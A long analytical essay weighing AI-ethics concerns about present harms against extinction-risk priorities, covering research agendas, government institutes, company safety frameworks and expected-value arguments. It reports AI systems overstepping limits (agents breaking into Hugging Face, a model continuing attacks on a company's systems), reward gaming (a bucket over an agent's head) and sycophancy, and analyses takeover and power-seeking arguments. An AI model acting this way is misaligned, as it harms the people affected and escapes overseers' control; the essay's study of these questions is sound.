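The 2025 Singapore Consensus began as a draft by a committee of eight prominent researchers. More than 100 people from 11 countries discussed it at a conference that April, and the writers revised it after several rounds of comments. They drew on earlier agendas from both traditions, including work by Hendrycks, Weidinger, Anthropic and the British government's institute.

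Its scope was narrower than this list of sources: it covered only technical research and concentrated on general-purpose systems, which can do many kinds of task. The hospital's algorithm and COMPAS each did a single task, so the best-documented cases of discrimination fell outside its main subject. It acknowledged that technical solutions for general-purpose systems were "necessary but not sufficient" for safety.

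They also looked for "areas of mutual interest", where rival companies and countries would all gain from sharing research. Their model was aviation, where Boeing and Airbus compete but cooperate on safety. This is a sensible way to find projects that American and Chinese researchers can both support, but it may also favour subjects on which people already agree. Participants from 11 countries would all agree that a model should not help someone make a pathogen, but they might have trouble agreeing on a definition of fairness. This explanation is a guess, because the writers do not give it as a reason for their choice of topics.

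The second conference met in May 2026, and its report followed in July. The 2025 edition had placed societal resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand failures and misuse of AI, in a short section at the end. The 2026 Singapore Consensus makes it one of four main parts. The report attributes the change to the growing number of incidents, such as cyberattacks and nonconsensual sexual images, which it says show that prevention alone is not enough.

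They also added a guide for policymakers, with an area called "Mental health and consumer protection". Its priorities include:

- ways to measure and prevent sycophancy
- quick and broad screening for unknown risks before a release
- trials of a product's effects on mental health, with a gradual release as in clinical trials
- monitoring to identify users who may be vulnerable
- clear procedures for raising concerns inside a company

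This closely resembles a list of what went wrong with GPT-4o. The paper refers to growing harms to users in general, so the connection with that episode and the later lawsuits is an inference, though a natural one.

The clinical trials would be especially useful, because they could provide the comparison with non-users that OpenAI's figures and the experiment by Fang and colleagues lacked. Monitoring is more problematic, because a company has to examine what people say in private to find vulnerable users, and false alarms are likely.

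Neither edition has a section on discrimination. A subject can come up without a heading, but the headings indicate what the writers most wanted funders and governments to notice. The International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence that the Singapore agendas complement, has changed in a similar way. Its 2025 edition had a section on bias. The 2026 edition sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It has no separate section on bias, but it has one on human autonomy that discusses AI companions.

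Harm to users has become a recognised part of AI safety within a few years. Discrimination was marginal to the field in 2016 and still is, except in DeepMind's taxonomies and similar lists. People who say that safety agendas neglect present harm are therefore treating two subjects with different histories as one.

### From safety to security

The British government founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to test advanced models. The institute's founding document listed biased outputs and systemic discrimination among the societal effects it would evaluate. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute. According to the government's announcement, the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would "not focus on bias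 or freedom of speech".

Kyle argued that the government's first duty was to protect people from those who would use AI against them and against the country's institutions. He said the government institute's work would not change. If so, bias had never been a large part of that work, and the government was mostly giving up a promise to work on it. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, objected that ministers had explicitly cut bias from the government institute's remit. He thought this could leave unaddressed a whole range of harms that the government had promised to tackle.

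Britain already has regulators for equality and data protection, so ministers could reply that this is a division of labour. But those regulators don't have the institute's technical staff or its early access to new models, so the institute would be much better placed to find out if an unreleased model treated one ethnic group worse.

The new name had less effect on the institute's coverage of harm to users. The research agenda that the institute published a few months later also dropped discrimination, but it kept some protection of users by including the resilience of society and the ways AI can influence people.

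Kyle may have had reasons beyond those he gave publicly. Three days before his announcement, Britain and the United States declined to sign the declaration of an international AI summit in Paris, where Vice President JD Vance had criticised what he called hand-wringing about safety. Some observers concluded that Britain was adapting to the new American administration. That explanation rests mainly on the timing.

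In the United States the political motive was explicit. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the American AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, complaining that "censorship and regulations" had been imposed under the guise of national security. The new centre was to work with companies on a voluntary basis, test for demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and assess foreign AI systems. In July the administration's AI Action Plan recommended revising the government's framework for managing AI risks to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change.

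The administration's reason was that AI should be objective and free of ideological bias. "Bias" therefore stayed on the American agenda, but it now referred mainly to political slant in a model's answers rather than worse treatment of a social group. A politically neutral model can still transcribe one group's speech badly. In March 2025, after similar changes to the instructions for the institute's research partners, Wired quoted a researcher who feared that the changes would leave ordinary people with unfair and unsafe systems.

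The British and American governments both kept national security risks on their research agendas and dropped bias, but for different reasons. The British government presented discrimination as a less serious risk, while the American government objected in principle to much of the earlier work. Neither decision resulted from new evidence about how much harm discrimination does, and a change of government could reverse either one.

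### What companies' safety frameworks track

Frontier safety frameworks influence what companies measure, though they are not research agendas. Their thresholds suit the risk of biological weapons fairly well, because a model either can or cannot give a novice substantial help.

Capability thresholds don't suit discrimination, because worse treatment of a group doesn't begin at a certain level of capability. The hospital's cost predictor treated a group worse even though it was a simple system. That partly explains why most frameworks have no trigger for discrimination. Silva and Oduro report two exceptions, NVIDIA and Cohere, which show that a company can include the subject. NVIDIA's framework lists large-scale unlawful discrimination among its hazards. Cohere's covers harm in ordinary use, including outputs that lead to illegal discrimination. This may be because Cohere sells mainly to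 other businesses, whose lawyers worry about such harm.

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion along with cybersecurity, weapons and the ability of models to act on their own. In 2024 OpenAI rated GPT-4o's persuasion risk as medium. In April 2025 it revised the framework and dropped persuasion from the tracked categories. Under the new criteria, for OpenAI to track a risk, it had to be plausible, measurable, severe and new, and the harm had to be either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars.

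These criteria exclude many harms. Unfair lending can harm millions of people, but it does so gradually, it existed before AI, and a court can order compensation. Emotional dependence on a chatbot builds up over months. OpenAI said it would instead deal with persuasion through its rules for how models behave, its restrictions on political campaigning, and investigations of misuse. This division of labour inside the company is defensible if the other rules can also stop a launch, because the point of a threshold is that a company can't ignore it when it is in a hurry.

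The GPT-4o update that flattered users came out about ten days later. A test for political persuasion would probably have missed the problem, since flattery isn't the same as persuasion, but the episode was an early sign that harm to users could get through OpenAI's other checks. The company later added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests.

Other institutions, by contrast, were adding harmful manipulation to their lists of risks. In July 2025 the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI named it as one of four risks that signatories must assess, alongside weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. That September, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its own framework, within six months of another leading company's decision to stop tracking a similar risk, although both companies had much the same evidence.

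In August 2026, Axios reported, OpenAI announced that it would rewrite its safety rules again. It did so because its agents had broken into Hugging Face the month before.

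## Whether concern about extreme risks takes effort from present harms

The distraction argument holds that concern about extreme future risks takes attention and resources away from the harm AI does now. Kate Crawford made a version of it in 2016, but it reached a wide public only in the spring of 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. Critics who had warned of this for years had an example when British ministers later told their AI institute to concentrate on security and not work on bias.

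### The letters and statements of 2023

The dispute began with the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 27,000 people had signed it by early May, including Elon Musk, Häggström, and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The signatories asked whether people should develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us".

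The Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems cited "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Margaret Mitchell and others. In a reply from DAIR (2023), they described the letter's hypothetical risks as the focus of a dangerous ideology, longtermism, that ignores actual harms. The harms they listed were exploited workers, stolen data, a flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. They wanted laws that would make companies disclose their training data and hold them responsible for what their products produce. Mitchell told Reuters (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*) that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have".

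The reply also claimed that the letter addressed none of these harms, which isn't quite fair. The signatories asked whether machines should flood the world with propaganda and automate all jobs. They also called for audits, legal liability and ways to mark synthetic media, the last of which Bender, Gebru and Mitchell supported. But the signatories wrote nothing about the workers who filter disturbing material for AI companies.

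On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence declaring that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, whose later studies compare safety and ethics research, also signed, so a signature was not proof of indifference to ethics. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, said in the *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* that governments needed to confront this danger while also dealing with immediate ones such as misinformation.

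*Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, a June 2023 editorial in Nature, objects to the focus on doomsday for two reasons. It argues that the image of an all-powerful machine spurs nations to compete, which attracts investment and weakens the case for regulation. It also argues that this image lets company executives and technologists dominate the discussion. The editorial calls for Britain's forthcoming AI summit to include researchers who study AI's harms and people from the communities most at risk. Marginal Revolution's *Nature on AGI risk* (2023) quotes that passage with apparent disapproval.

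### What the argument has to establish

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, found that critics had made the distraction argument mostly in the press and seldom worked it out. Their own reconstruction starts from the effects that critics attribute to talk of extinction, such as hype and the influence of executives. A more general version doesn't depend on anybody's motives:

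1. Attention, money and political capacity are limited.
2. Concern about extreme risk takes a growing share of them.
3. That share would otherwise have gone to present harms.
4. Present harms have the better claim to it.

Without the last premise, the others would show only that resources had moved, not that anyone had misdirected them. Much of the disagreement is probably about that premise. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to analyse interviews from a popular podcast and found that guests who disagreed about existential risk differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about causes. Someone who expects a catastrophe within ten years won't consider preparing for it a distraction, however much money it takes.

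Time, money and attention are limited, at least in the short run. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 essay in Noema, warned that fear of a rogue superintelligence could distract regulators, the public and researchers from surveillance and disinformation, because people have finite attention and take cues from one another about where to direct it. The philosopher Huw Price, who criticises Nature's editorial in *Big bang, low bar* (2024), also grants that time and money are finite. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, call the scarcity a "false appearance", because they think that work on safe machines would help with the other problems as well. Some of it would, but a legislative committee still has limited time.

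However, a limited resource can grow, which makes the second and third premises easy to confuse. Suppose a newspaper runs 100 stories about AI in a month, 10 on extreme risks and 40 on present harms. After a famous scientist's warning, it runs 300 in a month, 90 on extreme risks and 100 on present harms. Extreme risks have risen from 10 to 30 percent of the AI coverage, and present harms have fallen from 40 to 33 percent. But the paper now runs more than twice as many stories about present harms, and the extra stories about extreme risks may have replaced coverage of other subjects, such as sport.

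### What people worry about

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about extreme risks makes people less concerned about present ones. They ran three online experiments in 2024, the first with 3,000 Americans, the second with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third with 4,800 Americans. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards.

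Three groups of participants each read five headlines with opening lines, one group about AI's existential threats, one about its immediate dangers and one about its benefits. A control group read none. To keep the style constant, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the New York Times. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

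The headlines about existential threats did what one would expect. They raised ratings of AI's capability to cause such threats by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Their effect on ratings of immediate harms was as follows:

| Rating of immediate harms | Earlier study | Third study |
|---|---|---|
| **AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5)** | +0.18 (first study) | +0.12 |
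| **Likelihood (1 to 10)** | +0.36 (second study) | +0.07 |
| **Impact if they happened (1 to 10)** | −0.42 (second study) | +0.11 |

After Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested, only the increase of 0.18 remained statistically significant. The fall of 0.42 had an adjusted P value of 0.051, just above the usual threshold of 0.05, and it did not recur in the larger third study. Regardless of what they had read, participants in that study thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

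The experiments are good evidence against the idea that fear of extinction drives out other fears, though the paper's title is slightly stronger than its results. They found no consistent distraction, which doesn't rule out a small one. Participants also rated each risk on its own scale, so they could rate both highly, whereas a minister with time for one bill has to choose. And critics worry about the effect of years of coverage, but the experiments showed participants five headlines on a single day.

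The experiments' main limitation is that they measured readers' judgements, not budgets or laws. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point, accepting the finding as evidence about individuals but leaving open what institutions put on their agendas, fund and regulate. It also cites an argument that influential agendas for governing AI can make documented harms less visible, which could happen even if the public kept worrying about them.

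Experts' concerns don't seem to have narrowed to extinction either. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts and asked each to choose, from 24 risks, the three that worried them most for 2025 to 2030. Only 26.8 percent chose weapons and cyberattacks, the most common answer, followed by the centralisation of power (23.5 percent) and disinformation (22.1 percent). One survey can't show a trend, but if the experts were focused on extreme risks, their answers would probably have been less scattered.

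The critics' case may be strongest on news coverage, since a safety researcher conceded the point long before 2023. Krakovna (2018), in *Is There a Trade-off Between Immediate and Longer-term AI Safety Efforts?*, called the overall effect of media attention on advanced AI risk "highly negative" because so much of it was alarmist, and said she would be very happy if the media stopped writing about superintelligence and covered current systems instead. Five years later she signed the letter calling for a pause. Swoboda and colleagues counter the critics with Google search data in which interest in AI ethics held steady or grew as fear of extinction spread. But the launch of ChatGPT could have increased both kinds of search, so the data can't show how much interest in ethics there would have been without that fear.

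### Money and researchers

Krakovna, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, also made the common argument that much of the funding for work on advanced AI took no money from present problems, because it came from donors with a particular interest in advanced AI, such as Open Philanthropy and Musk, who were unlikely to fund other safety work. She described "two growing pies that don't overlap very much", and noted that her institute's first grants had supported some work on AI's current economic and legal effects.

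This argument is about what donors would otherwise have done, and it is plausible for those who chose the cause because of longtermism. Early figures on funding for work on present harms are consistent with it. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which Joy Buolamwini founded, $0.57 million over five years. In August 2023, three months after the statement on extinction, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. Its support for DAIR rose from about $0.33 million a year to $0.55 million. Foundations can take many months to decide on a grant, though, so Ford may have decided on these increases before the alarm about extinction.

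Later commitments are more informative. In October 2025 ten American foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, announced Humanity AI, a programme to spend $500 million over five years on making AI serve people and communities. This suggests that fear of extinction has not ended philanthropic interest in present problems. But the programme also covers subjects such as education and culture, and the total doesn't show how much of the money the foundations would have spent on AI anyway. A better test would be whether individual donors who began funding work on extreme risk cut their grants for work on fairness.

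The reply is weaker where a single budget pays for both kinds of work. A company has one budget for testing a model before release, and a government institute has a fixed number of engineers. If half of those engineers spend the spring testing for biological weapons risks, they can't also test in that time whether the model treats Black patients worse. Krakovna's point about donors doesn't apply here. Critics of extreme-risk research therefore have a better case about companies and public agencies than about philanthropy, but they would need to see internal budgets to prove it, and companies rarely publish those.

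Work on advanced AI could also draw researchers away from present harms. Krakovna thought that so few people had moved into it by 2018 that other subjects had lost very little, and that the two kinds of problem attracted different people. Research on advanced AI has since grown a great deal, but at the conferences Silva and Oduro studied, ethics papers stayed at roughly the same share of each year's total from 2020 to 2025, while the number of safety papers multiplied.

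### Summits and laws

Britain's AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, is probably the clearest case of an official event prioritising extreme risks. Of its four round tables on risk, three covered subjects such as misuse and loss of control, and one covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers said that they did not mean to minimise bias or misinformation, and that existing international processes and national governments were better placed to handle them. Swoboda and colleagues find this reasonable, and compare it to a climate summit that concentrates on global warming and leaves air pollution to others.

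That defence works only if the others do their part, and Britain later removed bias from its own institute's remit. The argument that extreme risks distract from present harms fits this decision better than most, though security against criminals and hostile states differs from preventing extinction. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the House of Lords had meanwhile sided with the critics, calling fears for human existence exaggerated and warning policymakers not to let them distract from more immediate issues.

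Laws and executive orders have more often covered both kinds of risk. President Biden's executive order on AI came out two days before the summit and dealt with bias, fraud and job losses as well as the safety of the most powerful models. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, which ended both kinds of protection. The European Union's AI Act is more revealing because its scope changed as fear of advanced AI grew. The 2021 proposal set strict rules for software that makes decisions about jobs or credit. After ChatGPT appeared, negotiators kept those rules and added duties for the most capable general-purpose models.

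In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. According to Swoboda and colleagues, he objected that the bill he vetoed might burden the state's AI companies and that it overlooked smaller, specialised models that could be just as disruptive. In the autumn of 2025 he signed a narrower law on catastrophic risk, and two weeks later a law on companion chatbots. If concern about catastrophe had used up the legislature's capacity, the chatbot law would probably have failed.

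These examples count against a simple version of the argument, in which each new measure on extreme risk displaces one on present harm. Sometimes worry about one danger of a technology makes people look harder at its others, as the forum post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* argues. But the examples don't prove that there was no trade-off. Perhaps the executive order would have contained stronger rules on discrimination if officials had not also been drafting rules for frontier models.

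### Whether companies want the distraction

Some critics think the distraction is deliberate. A writer in The Wire Science argued that it costs AI companies far less to point to a hypothetical threat than to deal with the harm they are already doing. Others suspected a plan to keep out competitors. The Conversation's *No, AI probably won't kill us all* reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman suggested that the American government license those it trusted to train AI models. Emad Mostaque, then head of the rival company Stability AI, called such licences "a kinda moat". Mostaque had signed both the letter and the statement, so he evidently took the danger seriously even though he distrusted licensing.

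*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) questioned the sincerity of the executives who signed the statement. It argued that if they believed current systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they should have shut down their data centres at once, which they did not do. But an executive might sincerely expect the danger to come from later systems, or think that a less careful rival would take over, however convenient those beliefs may be.

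Swoboda and colleagues doubt that companies behave as the charge implies. (One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute.) They point out that the tobacco and energy industries played down the risks of their products, and that frightening the public is an odd way to avoid regulation. When Google's image generator produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures in 2024, its chief executive called them unacceptable and took the feature offline. This is weak evidence, because most companies would withdraw a product that was publicly embarrassing them. Also in 2024, whistleblowers from OpenAI complained that the company's agreements with employees kept them from alerting regulators to safety risks, which looks more like suppressing talk of danger than encouraging it.

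The bill that Newsom vetoed is better evidence on whether companies talk about catastrophe only to avoid rules on their current products. The bill was confined to catastrophic risks, so it should have suited companies with that motive, yet OpenAI, Google and Meta all argued against it. This suggests that avoiding those rules was not the only reason for talking about extreme risk. Their opposition doesn't make the companies look much better, since OpenAI's Sam Altman had signed a statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

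Executives have also used the distraction argument. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that AI's current problems deserved full attention and dismissed much of the rest as speculative and futuristic. Aidan Gomez, the head of Cohere, objected to talk of doomsday at the British summit. A company that wants no rules on its most capable models has an obvious reason to make this argument. Since either position can serve a commercial interest, motives alone don't show which is right. Price recommends that decision-makers ignore attacks on the motives of people who warn them of risks, unless the attacks bear on whether the warning is credible.

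Talk of extinction did not prevent the chatbot laws or the lawsuits against OpenAI, even if some companies hoped it would protect their current products.

### The mirror argument

The same reasoning can be reversed to argue that present harms take a growing share of limited attention, money and political capacity, that this share would otherwise have gone to preparing for extreme risks, and that extreme risks deserve it more. People who work on extreme risks seldom say this so bluntly, but some describe something like it. Conn, for example, complains that the insistence on short-term issues at the 2016 White House symposia crowded out extreme risks.

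The evidence that concern about present harms takes effort from extreme risks has the same gaps. Present harms certainly take up some of lawmakers' time. California's deepfake bills became law in the same season that its bill on catastrophic risk failed, but nothing in Newsom's stated reasons suggests that he would have signed that bill if he had not been busy with the deepfake bills. Krakovna's point about donors applies too. A foundation that cares about civil rights was never going to pay for research on superintelligence, so its grants to the Algorithmic Justice League took nothing from that research. The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi included a group that read only about immediate dangers, which could have tested the argument directly, but the regressions they discuss concern the headlines on existential threats.

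There is some reason to expect the opposite effect. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns about extinction have not produced lasting public mobilisation, partly because people avoid thinking about death and have trouble imagining exponential growth. They find that concern about AI rises more when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. Campaigners against extreme risk could therefore win more support by talking about present harms, but that support may not extend to work on extreme risks. A parent who wants companion apps to be safe for her son may have no opinion on how companies should test for loss of control.

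In March 2026, Florida's governor directed state agencies to work with the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter, on a training course for crisis counsellors and a form for residents to report harm from AI, with a focus on companion apps. The institute has only a few dozen full-time staff, so work on the course takes time from its work on superintelligence. In this small case, the institute chose to shift effort from extreme risks to present harms.

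## Arguments for putting one kind of risk first

Suppose a funder has money for one more grant and must choose between an audit of hospital software and research on preventing an AI takeover. Settling the distraction argument wouldn't help her much. It concerns where effort has gone, and she needs to know where it should go next. People who favour the takeover research usually rely on some version of these premises:

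1. Human extinction would be far worse than any harm AI does now.
2. Nobody could undo it.
3. Few people are working to prevent it.
4. The research has to begin before the danger arrives.

Two of the best-known statements of this case are Nick Bostrom's 2013 paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* and Toby Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice*. Both cover existential risks in general, including engineered pandemics and AI, so applying their reasoning to AI requires the further premise that AI could cause an existential catastrophe.

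### The size of the stakes

Bostrom's argument uses expected value, which is the size of a benefit multiplied by the probability of getting it. Here is an invented example. Programme A corrects hospital software and is certain to save 100 lives. Programme B costs the same and pays for research on controlling advanced AI. It lowers the chance of a catastrophe that would kill all 8 billion people, but only by one in ten million. Its expected benefit is 8 billion divided by 10 million, or 800 lives, so B looks eight times better than A. The result depends heavily on that small probability:

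| Reduction in the risk | Expected lives saved by B | Better programme |
|---|---|---|
| **1 in 10 million** | 800 | B |
| **1.25 in 100 million** | 100 | Neither |
| **1 in 100 million** | 80 | A |

Nobody can measure which row is right. Researchers can show that a drug cuts deaths from 2 percent to 1 percent by comparing thousands of patients who take it with thousands who don't, but they can't run a trial like that for human extinction. Programme B might even raise the risk of extinction, perhaps by helping companies build powerful systems sooner. If it has a 55 percent chance of lowering the risk by one in ten million and a 45 percent chance of raising it by the same amount, the expected benefit falls to 80 lives, and Programme A is better again.

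Defenders of B can reply that the funder has to guess either way. If she chooses A on these terms, she is betting that B's true effect is smaller than 1.25 in a hundred million, which she can't measure either. This is a good reason not to treat B's benefit as zero, but it doesn't support the figure of 800.

Bostrom also counted people who do not yet exist. If Earth can support a billion people at a time for another billion years, and each lives for a century, there could be 10 million billion future lives. Even a reduction in risk of one in a hundred million would be worth 100 million lives. B would beat A unless its effect was smaller than one in a hundred trillion, so the uncertainty in the table hardly affects the comparison.

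Many people think this argument proves too much. A third programme with a one in a trillion chance of preventing extinction would have an expected value of 10,000 lives, so it would outrank the certain rescue of 100 patients. People could make the same case for almost any project by telling a story about how it might prevent extinction. Bostrom himself has written about a version of this problem, known as Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger with no evidence persuades someone to hand over his wallet by promising a large enough reward.

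One can also dispute whether future lives should count in this way. The philosopher Jan Narveson argued in the 1970s that we should make people happy, but that making more happy people is morally neutral. On that view, extinction is terrible for those who die, but the absence of later generations wrongs nobody. Bostrom has a reply that doesn't require rejecting Narveson's view. Our moral views may be mistaken, and humanity can correct them only if it survives, so people who are unsure have a reason to keep the option open. But that reason doesn't justify multiplying by 10 million billion. The funder could also consider only the 8 billion people alive now, as Häggström prefers to do, in which case she would go back to using the table.

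### Whether AI could take over

Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI within a century at one in ten, and warned that the true figure could easily be three times higher or lower. If he is right, and the catastrophe would kill everyone, Programme B needs to remove only a millionth of that risk to save its expected 800 lives. If the chance is one in ten million, B would have to remove the risk completely to save as many.

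Joe Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, broke the argument for an AI takeover by 2070 into six steps and gave a probability for each, assuming the earlier ones were true. The table shows his estimates from 2021 beside those of an invented sceptic who doubts two of the steps:

| Step | Carlsmith, 2021 | Invented sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| **People can build powerful AI agents at a practical cost** | 65% | 65% |
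| **They have strong incentives to do so** | 80% | 80% |
| **Aligned agents are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use** | 40% | 10% |
| **Some misaligned agents seek power over people in high-impact ways** | 65% | 10% |
| **This grows until humanity has lost all power** | 40% | 40% |
| **That loss is an existential catastrophe** | 95% | 95% |
| **All six** | About 5% | About 0.2% |

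Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad questions the third and fourth steps. Both depend on instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will want some of the same things, such as power, because these help with almost any goal.

Thorstad accepts that power is useful for many goals. But an agent usually has several goals and won't sacrifice all the others to one. He writes that money would help him with many of his aims, but he still wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it. To attempt a takeover, an agent would also have to want so much power that getting it would permanently disempower humanity. An AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but not dangerously so.

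The usual evidence for worse misalignment comes from systems that pursued the wrong goal. One agent earned rewards for having few visibly dry tomato plants, so it put a bucket over its head. Another learned to open chests with keys, but when keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad points out that many such systems were very simple, and argues that language models understand instructions much better. He asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly. It refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research.

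A model's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of how it would act with tools and a task to finish. In 2026, one of Anthropic's models kept attacking a company's systems after concluding that they were probably real. This behavior fell far short of seeking control over humanity, so it doesn't refute Thorstad, but it suggests that understanding an instruction and staying within its limits are different abilities.

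Thorstad also examines an attempt to prove mathematically that AI agents will tend to seek power. Alexander Turner and colleagues showed in 2021 that, for most possible sets of values, an agent does better by keeping its options open. In a simplified version, an agent can shut down or enter a room with three places where it could stay. If someone shuffles the values of these four outcomes at random, shutdown is best only a quarter of the time, so the agent usually does better by staying on.

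Thorstad imagines that engineers replace the single shutdown state with a "Dreamland" that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland contains ten harmless activities, such as counting sheep, one of them will be best in ten out of 13 shufflings. If real agents behaved like this, engineers could easily make them safe. But if a clever agent would see Dreamland as just another kind of shutdown, counting outcomes doesn't predict what it will do. Training also doesn't shuffle values at random, just as a person who would help an old lady across the road was not equally likely to grow up wanting to rob her.

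These are good objections to the proof, and they show that the informal argument needs more evidence about how training shapes an agent's goals. Thorstad claims only that the leading arguments don't establish the danger, not that there is none. Even for the invented sceptic, who puts the probability at 0.2 percent, the expected-value argument holds if Programme B removes at least a twenty-thousandth of the risk. A critic who uses these objections to reject that argument has to defend a far lower probability or show that the research wouldn't help.

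### Irreversibility, neglect and an early start

The philosopher Derek Parfit asked people to compare peace, a war that kills 99 percent of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. With 8 billion people alive, the first war would kill 7.92 billion, and the second would kill only 80 million more. Parfit still thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because survivors could rebuild and have descendants. Bostrom uses the same comparison. The argument that irreversible harm is worse therefore depends largely on how much weight we give to future people.

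People usually make technology safer by studying accidents, as investigators did after Uber's self-driving car crash, but nobody would be left to study human extinction. This supports spending more on prevention than we would for a disaster with survivors. Smaller harms can be irreversible too, since correcting a hospital's software can't help a patient who has already died because the hospital overlooked her.

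Ord illustrated the neglect of extreme risks by observing that humanity spends more on ice cream each year than on making sure its technologies don't destroy it. The first researchers on a problem can choose the easiest and most useful work, so an extra grant should achieve more where few people are working. Very few of the safety papers in Silva and Oduro's count addressed extreme risks directly, although audits of real algorithms were nearly as rare in ethics. Money is less scarce than it was. Thorstad notes that the Future of Life Institute alone has received more than $600 million. A shortage of researchers may mean that nobody has found a promising way to begin, and in that case the next grant could achieve very little.

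The argument for starting early is strongest for work that takes a long time, such as training researchers or developing tests. If a company discovers a month before launch that its model resists correction, it doesn't have time for a decade of research. But early researchers may prepare for the wrong technology. Some older warnings described a machine that received its goal as one literal instruction, and Thorstad argues that language models have made that picture less convincing. Other early problems have remained more relevant, including the 2016 agenda's question of how to supervise a system when people can check only a little of its work.

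### Certain harm to people who are already worse off

Those who would choose Programme A also have four main premises:

1. The harm is certainly happening.
2. Researchers can identify the people it happens to.
3. Many of those people are already disadvantaged.
4. Researchers can check whether a remedy works.

Knowing that a hospital's algorithm passed over sick Black patients doesn't require forecasting new technology. But certainty about a harm doesn't guarantee that a particular project will reduce it. One expert who took part in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* described a formula for estimating kidney function. Some versions overestimate it in certain groups, so patients in those groups miss out on transplants and may die waiting. The expert asked what to compare these deaths with, since the realistic alternative might be an expensive blood test that the same patients'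 insurance wouldn't cover. The number of lives a better formula would save also has to be estimated, though researchers could refine that estimate with hospital records.

Some people would understandably choose A because they want to be sure of helping somebody. Caution can also lead to B, because a person who cares most about avoiding the worst outcome would give up more to make extinction a little less likely.

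The second premise matters to people who think we should compare individual claims instead of adding up benefits. In the invented example, A saves 100 people from dying, while B raises each of 8 billion people's chance of survival by one in ten million. Each of the 100 has a much stronger claim to A than anyone has to B. However, the same reasoning counts against many vaccination programmes, which give each child a small benefit, and no one ever learns which children they saved. It is also easy to exaggerate how identifiable an algorithm's victims are. Before Obermeyer and colleagues' audit, the overlooked patients were known only as people with low scores.

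Helping the disadvantaged may be worth more than giving the same help to people who are better off. If the funder therefore counts each life saved by A twice, B has to reduce the risk by 2.5 in a hundred million to match it, instead of 1.25. This means B has to achieve more, but it doesn't settle which programme should come first. A catastrophe would presumably kill disadvantaged people too, and they might be the least protected if it stopped short of extinction.

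The hospital case is the best example of a remedy researchers could check, because they could measure how much the new target reduced the bias. A critic might say that measurable problems attract effort because they are measurable. A doctoral student needs results within a few years and a funder wants evidence of success, so both have a reason to prefer problems with good data, even when a vaguer problem is more serious. This preference also distorts priorities among present harms, because counting a face classifier's errors is easier than finding out whether a chatbot has made a widower lonelier.

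On the other side, Programme A has the advantage that measurement lets its researchers discover when they are wrong. The people running Programme B could fail for twenty years without knowing it. A would have this advantage even if extinction were the more important problem.

### The argument from justice

Another argument for putting present harms first rests on what an organisation owes the people it harms, and doesn't depend on how many lives each programme saves. Someone who damages a neighbour's car still owes the neighbour for the repair after giving the same amount to charity, even a very good one. Similarly, if a hospital's software overlooked a patient and the hospital told her it had spent the money for fixing the software on preventing extinction, she could answer that the hospital owed her fair treatment, and that a speculative benefit to other people didn't remove that obligation.

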